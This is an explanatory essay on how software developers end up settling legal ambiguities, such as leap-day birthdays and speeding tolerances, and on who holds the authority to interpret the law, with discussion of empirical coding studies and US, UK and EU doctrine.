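# Who holds interpretive authority when engineers settle legal ambiguities in code

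## How software comes to settle legal questions

Laws are often unclear, but a program that applies one has to return a definite result. Whoever writes the program therefore settles on a reading of the law, often before any lawmaker or judge has considered the point, and the program applies that reading to everyone it reaches. Interpretive authority is the recognised power to say what a legal text means in a way that binds other people. Legislatures, agencies and courts hold it in different shares. Engineers mostly do not hold it, yet their choices affect who gets a benefit, how a driverless car behaves at a crossing and how much tax people owe.

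### A birthday on 29 February

A person born on 29 February 2008 who gains a right "on turning 18" does so in 2026, which has no 29 February. A program that checks the person's age must treat either 28 February or 1 March as the birthday, so whether it accepts an application made on 28 February depends on which date it uses.

Programmers rarely write their own calendar arithmetic and instead call a library, a package of ready-made functions. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) compared several libraries in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* and found that they disagree. Java's standard date library moves an impossible date back to the last real day of the month, which here gives 28 February 2026. The date tool in Coreutils, a set of basic command-line utilities, moves it forward to 1 March. Google Sheets does either, depending on the function. For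 someone born on 29 February 2004, its EDATE function put the eighteenth birthday at 28 February 2022, while its DATEDIF function gave the person's age as 17 until 1 March.

Some legislatures have settled when a person born on 29 February has a birthday in a non-leap year. Under Scotland's *Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991*, the relevant anniversary is 1 March, so a program that relies on Java's arithmetic is a day out. But under the Scottish regulations on Best Start Grants, a benefit for families with young children, the birthday is 28 February (*2018 No. 370*, 2018). A developer who uses the same age function for both purposes gets one of them wrong. In England and Wales, under *Part I Reduction of Age of Majority and Related Provisions* of the Family Law Reform Act 1969, a person attains an age at the start of the "relevant anniversary" of the date of birth. The provision has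 no rule for leap days, so on the text alone the programmer has a choice.

An Australian court has had to make the same choice in a criminal case, which Jeremy Gans describes in the University of Melbourne's *The High Court’s birthday pinch*. A woman born on 29 February 2000 was charged over offences allegedly committed on 28 February 2018, and the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory had to decide whether she was a child or an adult on that day. Associate Justice Verity McWilliam held that she turned 18 on 1 March. In the Northern Territory, which has its own leap-year rule, she would have become an adult a day earlier. The court also had to deal with an old common-law rule that a programmer would be unlikely to guess from the word "birthday", under which a person comes of age at the start of the day before the birthday. Most Australian legislatures have abolished that rule,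 but in 1985 South Australia's Supreme Court reluctantly followed it and held that a person accused of a rape on the day before his eighteenth birthday must stand trial as an adult.

For the person born in 2008, the date in 2026 is 1 March under Scotland's general rule and in the Australian Capital Territory, but 28 February in the Northern Territory. The wording of the English statute leaves the date open. A program that uses the same date everywhere will therefore be wrong in at least one of these jurisdictions. Monat and colleagues conclude that the choice to round up or down is "itself a legal rule". They had to make that choice when coding French housing benefits in Catala, a programming language designed for tax and benefits law. For a claimant born on 29 February, they rounded up to 1 March, and they were still trying to reach the responsible agencies for clarification when they published.

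### Why the text runs out

The birthday problem is one of ambiguity, because the text supports two or more distinct readings. Solum (2010), in *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction*, gives the example of "cool", which can describe a cold room or a stylish trumpet player. A vague term, by contrast, has borderline cases and no sharp boundary. Solum's example is "tall", and the law has many others, such as "reasonable" and "undue". Context usually shows which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended, but it cannot show the exact height at which a person becomes tall.

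Solum separates interpretation, which finds out what the words mean, from construction, which gives them legal effect, and argues that vagueness in a constitution always calls for construction. Courts, political bodies and private parties all engage in construction. On that account, a programmer who sets a "reasonable distance" at a specific number of metres has moved beyond interpretation into construction.

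A gap is a situation the text does not provide for. The English birthday rule could count as one, since 2026 has no 29 February on which an anniversary could fall, though whether to call it a gap or an ambiguity is partly a matter of taste. *The Power of Interpretation* (McGinnis 2021) treats contradictions between provisions as a further category. Discretion differs from all of these because the legislature deliberately leaves the choice to somebody, as when a minister "may" grant a licence or a judge may impose any fine up to a limit. There is no right answer for the programmer to find, because the legislature wanted a person to decide each case.

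Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, fixes the outcome in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with due care, leaves the outcome to judgment once the facts are known. Rules are easy to express in code but standards are not, so a standard written into ordinary code tends to become a rule that nobody enacted. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, quotes the observation that system designers favour formal rules while policy makers are happier applying principles to situations.

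Some of the openness in legal language is accidental, but some is intended, as Lanius points out in *Strategic Indeterminacy in the Law*. Legislators write for a mixed audience and for circumstances they cannot foresee, and open wording can adapt where precise wording would fail. Sometimes they cannot agree on anything more precise. Precision also takes a lot of effort. Monat and colleagues count 27 later notes and amendments to the US federal rule on computing deadlines for court filings, even though the rule mostly concerns counting days. The legal scholar Laurence Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, treats open language as part of the nature of law. A legal rule has value only when someone reads it in context, and those who enact it know that its meaning may shift as society changes.

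### Who normally interprets

Conventionally, a legislature writes the text of a law, agencies apply it, and courts issue binding decisions in disputes about it. Agencies also publish guidance on how they understand the text. The legislature may have delegated to them the power to fill in details, and courts may give their readings some weight. As Timothy Endicott explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, a court's ruling can be conclusive for the parties, and for later cases if it becomes a precedent, even where the court departs from what the lawmaker communicated.

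One of Endicott's examples is the English case *Garner v Burr*. Lawrence Burr had taken a chicken coop on wheels onto the road without the tyres that the law required on a "vehicle". The magistrates and the Lord Chief Justice knew the English word equally well but disagreed about whether the law covered the coop. The appeal court sent the case back with instructions to convict, and its reading prevailed because of its authority as the appeal court. *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation* separates two tasks in such a ruling: working out what the law already is, and giving a judgment that helps to determine what the law is. Anyone can attempt the first task, as programmers do, but the second requires holding an office.

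Drivers, taxpayers and companies must interpret the law in order to obey it, and they bear the consequences if a court later disagrees with them. Even official help can be unsafe to rely on. Monat and colleagues cite *Bowles v. Russell*, a 2007 US case in which a court had told Bowles that he had 17 days to file an appeal when the rules allowed 14. He filed within the 17 days but after the 14, and lost the appeal because it was late. Engineers also can't simply look up the correct method of interpretation, because scholars remain deeply divided over what it is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation*.

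### A coded reading and a lawyer's opinion

A coded interpretation, meaning the reading of a legal text that a program applies, works differently from a lawyer's opinion. When a company asks a lawyer about the 29 February problem, the lawyer writes an opinion for that one client, gives reasons and usually admits some doubt. The company may ignore the opinion or ask another lawyer.

To begin with, the developer fixes it before any case arises. McWilliam heard argument about a particular plaintiff and knew what hung on the answer. The author of a date library knew of no plaintiff at all, and may never have thought of the function as having anything to do with law. (Whether programmers notice such choices is something that researchers have since tested by experiment.)

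A clerk's miscount affects one file, but a software library's reading applies wherever developers use it for this kind of calculation. The Python library dateutil, which also rounds down, is among the twenty most downloaded Python packages. This uniformity has merit because two applicants with the same birth date get the same answer, which a group of clerks cannot guarantee, but it also means that a mistake repeats until somebody finds it. A difference of one day can change how much tax someone owes. Under US tax law, a widowed and unmarried person who sells the family home no later than two years after the spouse's death can, on certain conditions, exclude up to $500,000 of gain from tax instead of $250,000. If the spouse died on 29 February 2004, a sale on 1 March 2006 meets the deadline under Coreutils's arithmetic but misses it under Java's.

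Code also applies a rule without giving anyone a chance to argue first. Hicks explains this by distinguishing regulative norms from constitutive ones. A speed limit is regulative because a driver can break it and argue afterwards about whether that was justified. A password check is constitutive because there is no login without the password, so nothing has happened to argue about. An online form that rejects applicants until 1 March is also constitutive. A clerk using an agency's paper manual, which also fixes a reading in advance and governs thousands of cases, can notice an odd case and ask a supervisor. Self-executing code, as Diver stresses, takes effect without a human interpreting anything first.

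Last, the person affected often cannot see how the code interprets the law. Java's date library rounds without warning. The French unemployment agency published source code for a benefit calculation but left out the date library its systems rely on. Ordinary software testing may also miss the problem. *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* (Grimmelmann, 2023) argues that what counts as a bug depends on the conventions of a technical community. Java's documentation describes the rounding, so the library works correctly by programmers' conventions, even though a Scottish lawyer checking whether someone is 18 would call the same output an error.

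### Lessig's claim and Diver's reply

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, popularised the slogan "code is law" in the late 1990s. He argued that software and hardware constrain what people can do online. *Regulation by Software* puts the point more strongly, claiming that code can constrain behaviour as effectively as law can. In *The Code Is the Law* (1999), Lessig took it as settled that "West Coast Code", the software industry's product, regulates, and asked whether it does so in the open. He noted that anyone with the training can inspect open code, much as lawyers can read a statute. In an essay for Harvard Magazine, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he feared that code could displace constitutional values before people understood what was happening. The result is often called de facto regulation, meaning that a reading of the law governs people's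 conduct in practice although no lawmaker adopted it.

Diver accepts that code regulates but denies that this makes it law. In Hicks's summary, code lacks law's ways of earning legitimacy beforehand and providing a remedy afterwards. A statute goes through debate, a vote and publication, and a person it harms can go to court, but a software library's rounding convention has been through none of this. In *Digisprudence* (2020), Diver lists the troublesome traits of code as ruleishness, opacity, immediacy, immutability, pervasiveness and private production. *Computational legalism*, from COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law in which Diver took part, describes code as often more powerful than a legal system and less adaptable. Since there is little room to reinterpret code once it runs, Diver wants its makers to build in legitimacy at the design stage through transparency, oversight,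 choice, delay and, above all, some way for people to contest the outcome.

Not every item on Diver's list fits every program. Immutability describes a blockchain, one of Diver's case studies, better than a website whose owner updates it weekly, and an agency can often correct its software faster than a parliament can amend a statute. A claimant may also have a right to appeal an agency's decision. The reply still applies in that case, because a claimant can hardly appeal against a rounding convention without knowing it exists.

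### Deciding, being entitled to decide, and answering for it

Lessig's claim is about who decides in practice. For the person born in 2008, that may be the programmer who wrote a date library, or a developer who chose the library for other reasons.

Having the authority to decide what people may do is different from influencing what they do, as Endicott illustrates with a police officer who waves a driver on. Because the law authorises the officer to direct traffic, the gesture gives the driver permission to proceed. A passer-by who made the same gesture might move just as many cars but would not give anyone permission. A programmer without delegated authority is in the same position as the passer-by, however many people the program influences. Monat and colleagues describe how large institutions can strictly separate developers from the officials in charge of legal policy, which makes it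 hard for a developer even to find out what the institution's policy is.

Monat and colleagues consider developers responsible for the legal effect of their programs, but a court might look instead to the agency that refused the claim or the company that sold the product. Until responsibility is settled, the loss tends to fall on the people the decision affects. When Louvois, the former French military payroll system, miscalculated soldiers' pay, some families received too much and had to pay it back years later.

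## Recognising that a coding decision is a legal decision

A developer who has not noticed a legal question cannot take it to someone entitled to answer it. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, leaves it to the programmer to make sure that a program follows the letter and intent of the law. That can mean choosing a reading. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) finds that the regulation on tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel, is often too unclear for software to enforce without such a choice. A handful of experiments bear on whether programmers realise they are making these choices.

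### One commute, 52 programs

Few laws look easier to code than a speed limit. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers were asked to write software that issues speeding tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They were given a file of speed limits and the speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and had two weeks to finish.

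*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, recounts that the students worked separately from the same numbers, yet their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The number depended largely on the instructions. Beyer's *Can We Harness AI?* (2023) reports that programs by students told to implement the "letter of the law" issued 498 tickets, while those by students told to implement its "intent" issued one. These figures are presumably averages, since each student wrote a separate program. The drive lasted 66 minutes, and the driver rarely exceeded the limit and never by more than 10 miles per hour. Another group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

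Suppose a car records its speed once a second on a road with a 55 mph limit, and for ten minutes every reading falls between 56 and 59. If the programmer treats each reading over the limit as an offence, the driver gets 600 tickets. If the programmer treats an unbroken run of such readings as one offence, the driver gets one ticket. If the programmer allows a tolerance of 5 mph, as many police officers do, the driver gets none. All three programs compare the same speeds with the same limit, and none has a bug in the ordinary sense.

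Smaller choices matter too. If the car slows to 55 for one second halfway through, the program that counts unbroken runs issues two tickets. If the sensor takes ten readings a second, the program that counts readings issues 6,000 for identical driving, so the engineer's choice of sampling rate determines the penalty. An officer with a speed gun seldom has to decide what counts as one offence or what to do about hills, which pushed the test car over the limit even with the cruise control set at the limit.

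Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, note that designers have to settle such points in advance. A legislature can settle some of them first. Virginia's speed-camera statute, in the text that the Virginia State Crime Commission (2025) circulated, applies a penalty only when a vehicle is travelling "at least 10 miles per hour above the posted speed limit". The statute therefore sets the tolerance, but a programmer who writes "more than 10" will still let off a driver doing exactly 65 in a 55 zone.

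The speeding experiment is better evidence that programmers interpret the law differently from one another than that they fail to notice they are interpreting it. A student told to follow the law's intent must have known that this involved some judgement. Some of the others realised this only when their programs issued far more tickets than any officer would. Afterwards, hardly anyone wanted to drive under the program they had written. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions one programmer who would agree to this if she could build in a secret exception for herself. The researchers also warned governments against outsourcing this kind of coding, because someone with rule-making authority needs to decide details that look minor.

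### A bankruptcy law in fifteen versions

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, come closer to showing what developers notice, because they recorded the whole process as 15 teams turned part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool. They collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings, along with the teams' conversations and regular snapshots of their code. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. The computer scientists had industry experience, and the law students had done professional legal work.

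The provision lists debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy. The teams' extract covered debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, domestic support such as child maintenance, and student loans. Bankruptcy can still cancel student loans if repayment would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependants. Escher and colleagues chose this text because it contains both a settled legal question and an open one. All courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment, so a person's child maintenance has no bearing on their student loan, but they disagree on what counts as undue hardship. Most federal appeals courts use the *Brunner* test, under which debtors must prove that they cannot maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to pay. Two use a more lenient test based on all the circumstances.

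Only two of the 15 tools got the settled part of the law right. Several teams thought a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One participant said this "doesn't seem right. But that seems like what it's saying", and the team carried on. Other tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans would never learn that relief might be available. That 13 teams got a clear rule wrong counts against the common advice to automate clear rules and leave vague standards to people.

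None of the nine computer-science teams recognised "undue hardship" as a legal problem. Six copied the phrase into a question and left users to work out whether it applied to them. Two used a definition from disability law, which concerns employers. One, a programmer working alone, left the exception out, so that tool told everyone their student loans would survive bankruptcy. Three teams read about the *Brunner* test but did not use it, because they believed they should stick to the statute's words. Copying the phrase leaves a person in debt, who may have no lawyer, to answer a question that divides appeals courts.

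All six mixed teams recognised that the phrase was open to interpretation, but five made the test stricter than the courts do. Three used only *Brunner*, and two combined it with the lenient test in a way that had no precedent. Many of the law students replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, which is easy to code. With the line at about $30,000, a family of four earning $31,000 would fail the test, although courts have often cancelled the loans of people above the line. Another tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges have been more generous, allowing debtors a television or a pet. The sixth team's law student refused to let software interpret the phrase at all, and the team's tool referred student debtors to a lawyer.

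Escher and colleagues suggest that turning vague law into code may generally push it towards harshness. Their evidence is limited to five teams and one phrase, so this is just a hypothesis worth testing. A generous threshold, such as twice the poverty line, is as easy to code as a harsh one. The law students seem to have chosen strict wording because they believed computers need clear-cut categories, and *Brunner* was the more clear-cut of the tests they found.

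### Why adding a lawyer did not fix it

In the mixed teams, the law student interpreted the statute and the computer scientist wrote the code. When one law student's partner asked for a view on the code, the student replied, "I'm just here for the legal help." Most of the teams went wrong when the law student had to convey the law to the computer scientist.

The programmers garbled spoken explanations, so five of the six pairs wrote an outline or a flowchart for the programmer to follow. One outline didn't make clear whether a "yes" should end the questions or lead to the next one. One flowchart stopped as soon as the user reported a fraud debt. Several law students had explained the law correctly out loud, which suggests that the errors arose when they wrote it as a design. The programmers treated the written design as final and resisted spoken corrections. When one law student pointed out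 that the tool was jumping to the wrong question, the programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team changed nothing.

Testing could have caught some of these errors, but the law students mostly left it to their partners, and half took no part in it. One programmer found a fault, then ran the tool again with slightly different answers. When no fault appeared, the programmer declared the problem fixed, and the law student accepted this.

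The mixed team that succeeded did not divide the work in the same way. Its law student asked what each file did, read aloud from court decisions, and then wrote the design as pseudocode, which is halfway between English and a programming language. Two computer scientists built the other correct tool. They disagreed about the statute until one looked up the citation, found an explanation by a consumer law charity, and persuaded the other. Only one of the six mixed teams and one of the nine other teams succeeded, which is far too little evidence to tell whether a lawyer helps with structure. Lawyers clearly did help teams see that "undue hardship" was a question, though most of the answers were poor.

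Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists were confident enough in their tool to say that court clerks without legal training could record its output as the official outcome of a case. None of the six law students agreed, although four were willing to put their tool on a legal advice website. Two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused to let their tool decide cases, and one of them belonged to the mixed team that got the structure right.

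The participants in Escher and colleagues' study were mostly students, and they worked remotely for a few hours on one piece of US law. The researchers compare these conditions to a hackathon or a small non-profit project, and warn against applying the results to firms such as the maker of TurboTax, which has refined its tax software over decades. A lawyer who stayed with a project for months might do much better.

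### Three lawyers and a copyright statute

If the hand-over between professions causes the trouble, lawyers could write the code themselves. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 in a logic language for rules and exceptions. In the first week, they worked separately on four exceptions to infringement: research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on key terms, then separately encoded the provisions on what copyright covers and what infringes it.

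The average similarity between the coders' encoded rules rose from 4.27% in the first week to 57.64% in the second. Witt and colleagues credit the increase to combined manual and automated checks of the code, so the meeting alone does not explain it. The coders also had more practice by then and were working on different sections of the Act.

These percentages compare the characters that the coders typed. One coder might write "fair_dealing_for_study" where another writes "study_use_is_fair". The two terms may mean the same thing, but their different spelling lowers the score. Two coders may also both write "fair_dealing" and have different ideas of what is fair. The scores therefore do not show whether the coders agreed about the law or read it correctly. But shared names do make it easier to join the pieces of code and to see where real differences lie.

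Even with agreed terms, the coders still made different choices about vague words, uncertain grammar, lists that were not exhaustive, and overlaps within the Act and with other texts. Witt and colleagues therefore want a separate step, called legal alignment, in which people compare the code with the statute's wording, context and purpose, and with court decisions. To save time, the coders were told to encode only the statute and leave out case law. Some doubts will remain even after legal alignment, because nobody can settle the facts of a future case in advance.

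### Kinds of unclear wording

This would be easier if developers could spot doubtful wording before they began. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) names underspecification alongside ambiguity as a source of trouble in laws that software will enforce. *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues) divides ambiguity into six types. It uses the term broadly, to cover vagueness and missing detail as well as words with two meanings, and takes its examples from a US regulation on electronic health records.

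| Type | What makes the wording unclear | Example | What a developer must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word or phrase has several meanings | "medication history for longitudinal care" | The complete history, or a shorter one for a particular purpose? |
| Syntactic | The grammar allows several readings | "electronically record, modify, and retrieve" | Does "electronically" apply to all three verbs? |
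| Semantic | The meaning depends on missing context | "compare two or more medication lists" | Compare them for cost, length or drug interactions? |
| Vagueness | There are borderline cases | "attribute, associate, or link" a test result to a record | Must the two always appear together on screen? |
| Incompleteness | The text gives too little detail | "certain users" may adjust warnings | Which users? |
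| Referential | It is unclear what the text refers to | "each meaningful use objective with a percentage-based measure" | Which objectives are those? |

Massey and colleagues taught the six types of ambiguity to graduate students on a privacy course and gave them 50 minutes with 104 lines of the regulation. The 17 students whose answers the study included found an average of 33.47 ambiguities each, or about one every three lines. Vagueness was the most common type.

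The students did not find the same ambiguities. All of them thought the paragraph on laboratory results was unclear, and all but one said so of the opening paragraph, but they agreed little on the other 21. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none beyond chance, their agreement was 0.04 on whether a paragraph was clear and about 0.005 on whether engineers should be able to build software that complied with it. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Students more interested in policy or business found 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists, who found 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness, so a team would probably do well to have both kinds of reader.

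So technically minded people can find plenty of ambiguities, at least when someone has just taught them what to look for. Escher's computer scientists received no such instruction, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Massey and colleagues think that no objectively correct list of ambiguities exists, so they could count what the students flagged but not what they missed. Participants did not always treat an ambiguity as a barrier to implementation, since 48% of the paragraphs they considered buildable contained something the same participants had marked as an unintended ambiguity.

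In a later study, *Modeling, Analyzing and Communicating Regulatory Ambiguity*, Kempe, Semsar and colleagues (2024) trained 11 graduate students with software backgrounds to mark up the "right to erasure" in the EU's data protection regulation. For each doubtful phrase, the students recorded its type, how much it affected the design, whether the lawmakers seemed to have intended it, and whether a developer could go ahead without further guidance. They first worked alone, then in three groups tried to agree on a joint version. Two groups succeeded and the third ran out of time. The study shows that developers can put useful questions to a lawyer, but no outside expert reviewed the results, so it doesn't show whether they ask the most important ones.

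### Warning signs in the code

Some legal choices first appear in the program, so a close reading of the statute will not catch them all. A speed limit, for example, does not specify a sampling rate. Reviewers also need to go through the code, and the list below gives places to look. Code that matches an item on the list may be correct, but somebody should be able to point to the statute, regulation, judgment or official guidance that supports the choice. If nobody can, the developer has probably made a legal decision.

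- Thresholds and tolerances. Look for every number that the code compares with something, and ask where it came from. Check "more than" against "at least". Red-light cameras, for instance, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, according to Hartzog and colleagues.
- Defaults. Find out what happens when the user skips a question or no rule matches. If a hardship question starts out at "no", the tool refuses relief to anyone who overlooks it.
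- Rounding. Check the direction and the stage at which it happens. A speed of 64.6 mph in a 55 zone is below Virginia's threshold for a penalty, but a program that rounds to the nearest whole number before comparing will issue one.
- Dates. Ask whether a deadline includes its last day, which time zone applies, and what the date library does with 29 February.
- Missing data. A blank income field is different from an income of zero. In the speeding example, a sensor that drops out for five seconds may turn one offence into two, depending on how the program treats the gap.
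- The order of exceptions. See whether one answer can end the questions early. Test the program on a person to whom several provisions apply at once, such as someone with a fraud debt, child maintenance and a student loan.
- Units. Ask what counts as one offence, one claim or one household, and whether the law or the data format made it so.
- Borrowed words. Be suspicious of a statutory phrase that appears unchanged in a question to the user, and of any definition that came from a web search. Make sure that it belongs to the right statute.

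Where the stakes justify the extra work, two developers can code the same provision independently and run both programs on the same awkward cases. Unlike comparing strings, comparing results isn't affected by variable names. If one program issues 600 tickets and the other issues one, the developers have found a question that someone else should answer. Matching results are less informative, because both developers may have made the same mistake, as several of Escher's teams did with the student loans.

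## Finding out who is entitled to decide

A developer who finds a legal question in the code next needs to know who is entitled to answer it. A court may have ruled on the point. If not, an agency may have done so, or may have the power to. Otherwise, the statute may leave the judgement to the firm. Quite often nobody has settled the question, and the developer has to choose an interpretation that no authority has endorsed.

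Suppose a company writes payroll software for home-care businesses in the United States. The Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime pay, exempts certain workers who provide "companionship services" to people who cannot care for themselves because of age or infirmity. The program must mark each worker as exempt or not, so it needs a rule for whether someone who cooks lunch and does the laundry counts as a companion. A programmer could easily write that rule, but Congress has given someone else the authority to decide.

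### Has a court ruled?

A court ruling usually ends the search, but only within that court's territory. A bankruptcy tool, for example, has to account for where the debtor lives, because the federal appeals courts disagree about "undue hardship".

Makers of digital tachographs have a harder time. A single EU regulation governs lorry drivers' hours in every member state, but national courts apply it. Guintchev and colleagues cite decisions by an administrative court in Valladolid, a police court in Cambrai and the local court in Cologne. A judge in Valladolid need not follow the Cologne court, so a manufacturer that sells the same device in all three countries can't rely on any one of their rulings. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a disputed interpretation for all of them.

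### What an agency's reading is worth

For forty years, US federal courts often had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The rule came from *Chevron*, a 1984 case about the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency had let states treat all the polluting equipment in one industrial grouping as if it sat under a single "bubble", and the parties disputed whether this fitted the statutory term "stationary source". Under *Chevron*, if Congress had spoken directly to the question, the judge applied what Congress said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen.

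The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that rule. Fishing businesses had challenged a regulation from the National Marine Fisheries Service, and the lower courts had used *Chevron* to side with the government. The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs federal agencies, requires judges to use their own judgement on questions of law. On the majority's view every statute has a single best meaning, and a reading that is not the best is not permissible either. Many ambiguities are accidents, so judges should not presume that Congress meant an agency to resolve them. The majority also complained that nobody had ever managed to define ambiguity well enough to make it the test. (Massey and colleagues' students, who barely agreed on which paragraphs of a regulation were clear, ran into the same trouble.)

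Agencies still have considerable power because Congress can delegate it to them. One of the majority's examples is the home-care exemption, which covers companionship services "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary" of Labor. The payroll developer should therefore code the definition from the regulation in force when the work was done. Other statutes give an agency discretion through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Either way, a court decides how far the delegated power extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it, but does not substitute its own preferred policy.

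An agency may also publish its view of a phrase that Congress never gave it power to define. Judges may still respect that view under *Skidmore*, a 1944 case, as having "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". How much respect they give it depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the point, how good its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. For a developer, a reasoned interpretation that an agency issued soon after the statute passed and has kept to since deserves much more weight than an unexplained website answer that reverses last year's, even if the same agency wrote both.

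This changes the risk of coding an agency's guidance. Under *Chevron*, a firm that followed a reasonable official reading was fairly safe until the agency changed that reading. Now a court may decide that the guidance was mistaken. Since the majority also holds that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, the program would then have been wrong from its first day. Some statutes protect people who relied on official guidance in good faith, so the developer also needs to check whether such protection applies. Older judgments are safer than older guidance, because the Supreme Court left standing the earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*, including *Chevron* itself.

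Critics doubt that courts are better placed to do this work. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024) reports the objection that the Court has taken over many policy decisions as well as legal ones. Andrew Mergen warns there that industries that rely on clear signals from regulators face instability. Software firms rely on such signals because they want a number they can put in the code. The majority answered that agencies had been free to change course under *Chevron*, so the stability was partly an illusion. In *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, Mulvey and Pepson (2026) find that the Court used *Loper Bright* in the term that began in October 2024 to stress independent review and the traditional tools for reading statutes. Mulvey was one of the fishing businesses' lawyers, so this account comes from the winning side.

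*Loper Bright* is based on a federal statute about federal agencies, so a developer who codes a state's benefit rules has to find out how that state's courts treat its agencies' interpretations of the law.

### When the agency hires a contractor

Agencies often buy their software, and a contractor's programmers will come across unclear provisions that nobody at the agency has considered. In the US, a doctrine from the 1930s limits how much public power can pass to private parties in this way.

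The Congressional Research Service, in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, traces this private nondelegation doctrine to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let a majority of coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The blog post *A modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017) explains that the Court treated the delegation as a breach of due process more than of the separation of powers. Officials are presumed to be disinterested, but the coal producers were regulating their competitors, an "unwilling minority" whose interests often conflicted with their own.

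Congress tried again, and this time private boards of coal companies could only propose prices, which an agency then approved, rejected or changed. The Supreme Court readily upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court (2025) applied the same distinction to the fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural and poor Americans. A private non-profit company administers the fund for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Each quarter the company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the carriers' projected revenues, and the FCC uses the two figures to set what carriers must pay. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamps the estimates. The Court rejected this argument because the company's figures cannot take effect without the FCC's approval, however freely the FCC gives it. The company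 may not make policy, and anyone it harms can have the FCC review the matter afresh. Where the rules are unclear or do not cover a situation, the company must ask the FCC rather than resolve the point itself.

That last duty would suit a software contract well. A contractor that sends each unclear provision to the agency and codes the answer resembles the company in the FCC case. The harder case is a contractor that picks a reading without telling the agency and delivers a finished system, which the agency then accepts as a whole. The FCC decision doesn't address whether the agency has thereby approved a rounding rule it never noticed. But the FCC receives cost estimates at least 60 days before the quarter begins and revenue estimates at least 30 days before, both with supporting documents, so it has a real chance to change them. An agency that accepts thousands of lines of code with no list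 of the legal choices in them has a much weaker claim to have made those choices.

The doctrine applies only when government hands over power. Nobody gave any power to whoever wrote a date library, so *Carter Coal* offers no remedy against the library's interpretation of the law, however many programs use it.

### When the law leaves it to the firm, or to nobody

Some statutes require a company to make legal judgements about other people, such as those under which online platforms must decide whether a post is illegal. More often, a statute only imposes a standard, like a duty to take reasonable care, and the company must work out what the standard requires before it acts.

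The effect of the word "reasonable" depends on whom the legislature addresses. An agency with power to make reasonable rules can choose among reasonable options, and a court will respect its choice. Drivers and companies with a duty to act reasonably have no power to define the term. They make their best guess, and a court may later decide that they guessed wrong.

When no court or agency has resolved an ambiguity, a firm that has to ship a product may still adopt a reading, but it cannot claim that Congress left the matter to it. The majority in *Loper Bright* wrote that where no agency is involved, an ambiguity "is not a delegation to anybody". The firm can at least ask the responsible agency, as the FCC's administrator must. The answer may be slow, as it was for Monat and colleagues, so a developer may need a provisional reading.

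### Britain and the European Union

British lawyers have long accepted that courts have the authority over legal meaning that *Loper Bright* has now restored to US courts. Francis Bennion, who wrote a standard British work on statutory interpretation, held that authoritatively declaring the legal meaning of an enactment is "the function of the court alone". In the same passage, which Diver quotes, Bennion warns that a court may react badly if an Act's drafter, or the politician who promoted it, tries to lay down what it means. If even the drafter cannot settle the meaning, a programmer in a government department cannot either.

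The EU gives private experts a more formal role. Much of its product law sets broad requirements, such as safety, and leaves private bodies like CEN and CENELEC to write the detailed technical standards. Once the European Commission publishes the reference of such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can usually depart from the standard, but must then show compliance without that presumption. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that such a standard forms part of EU law and that the Court can therefore interpret it.

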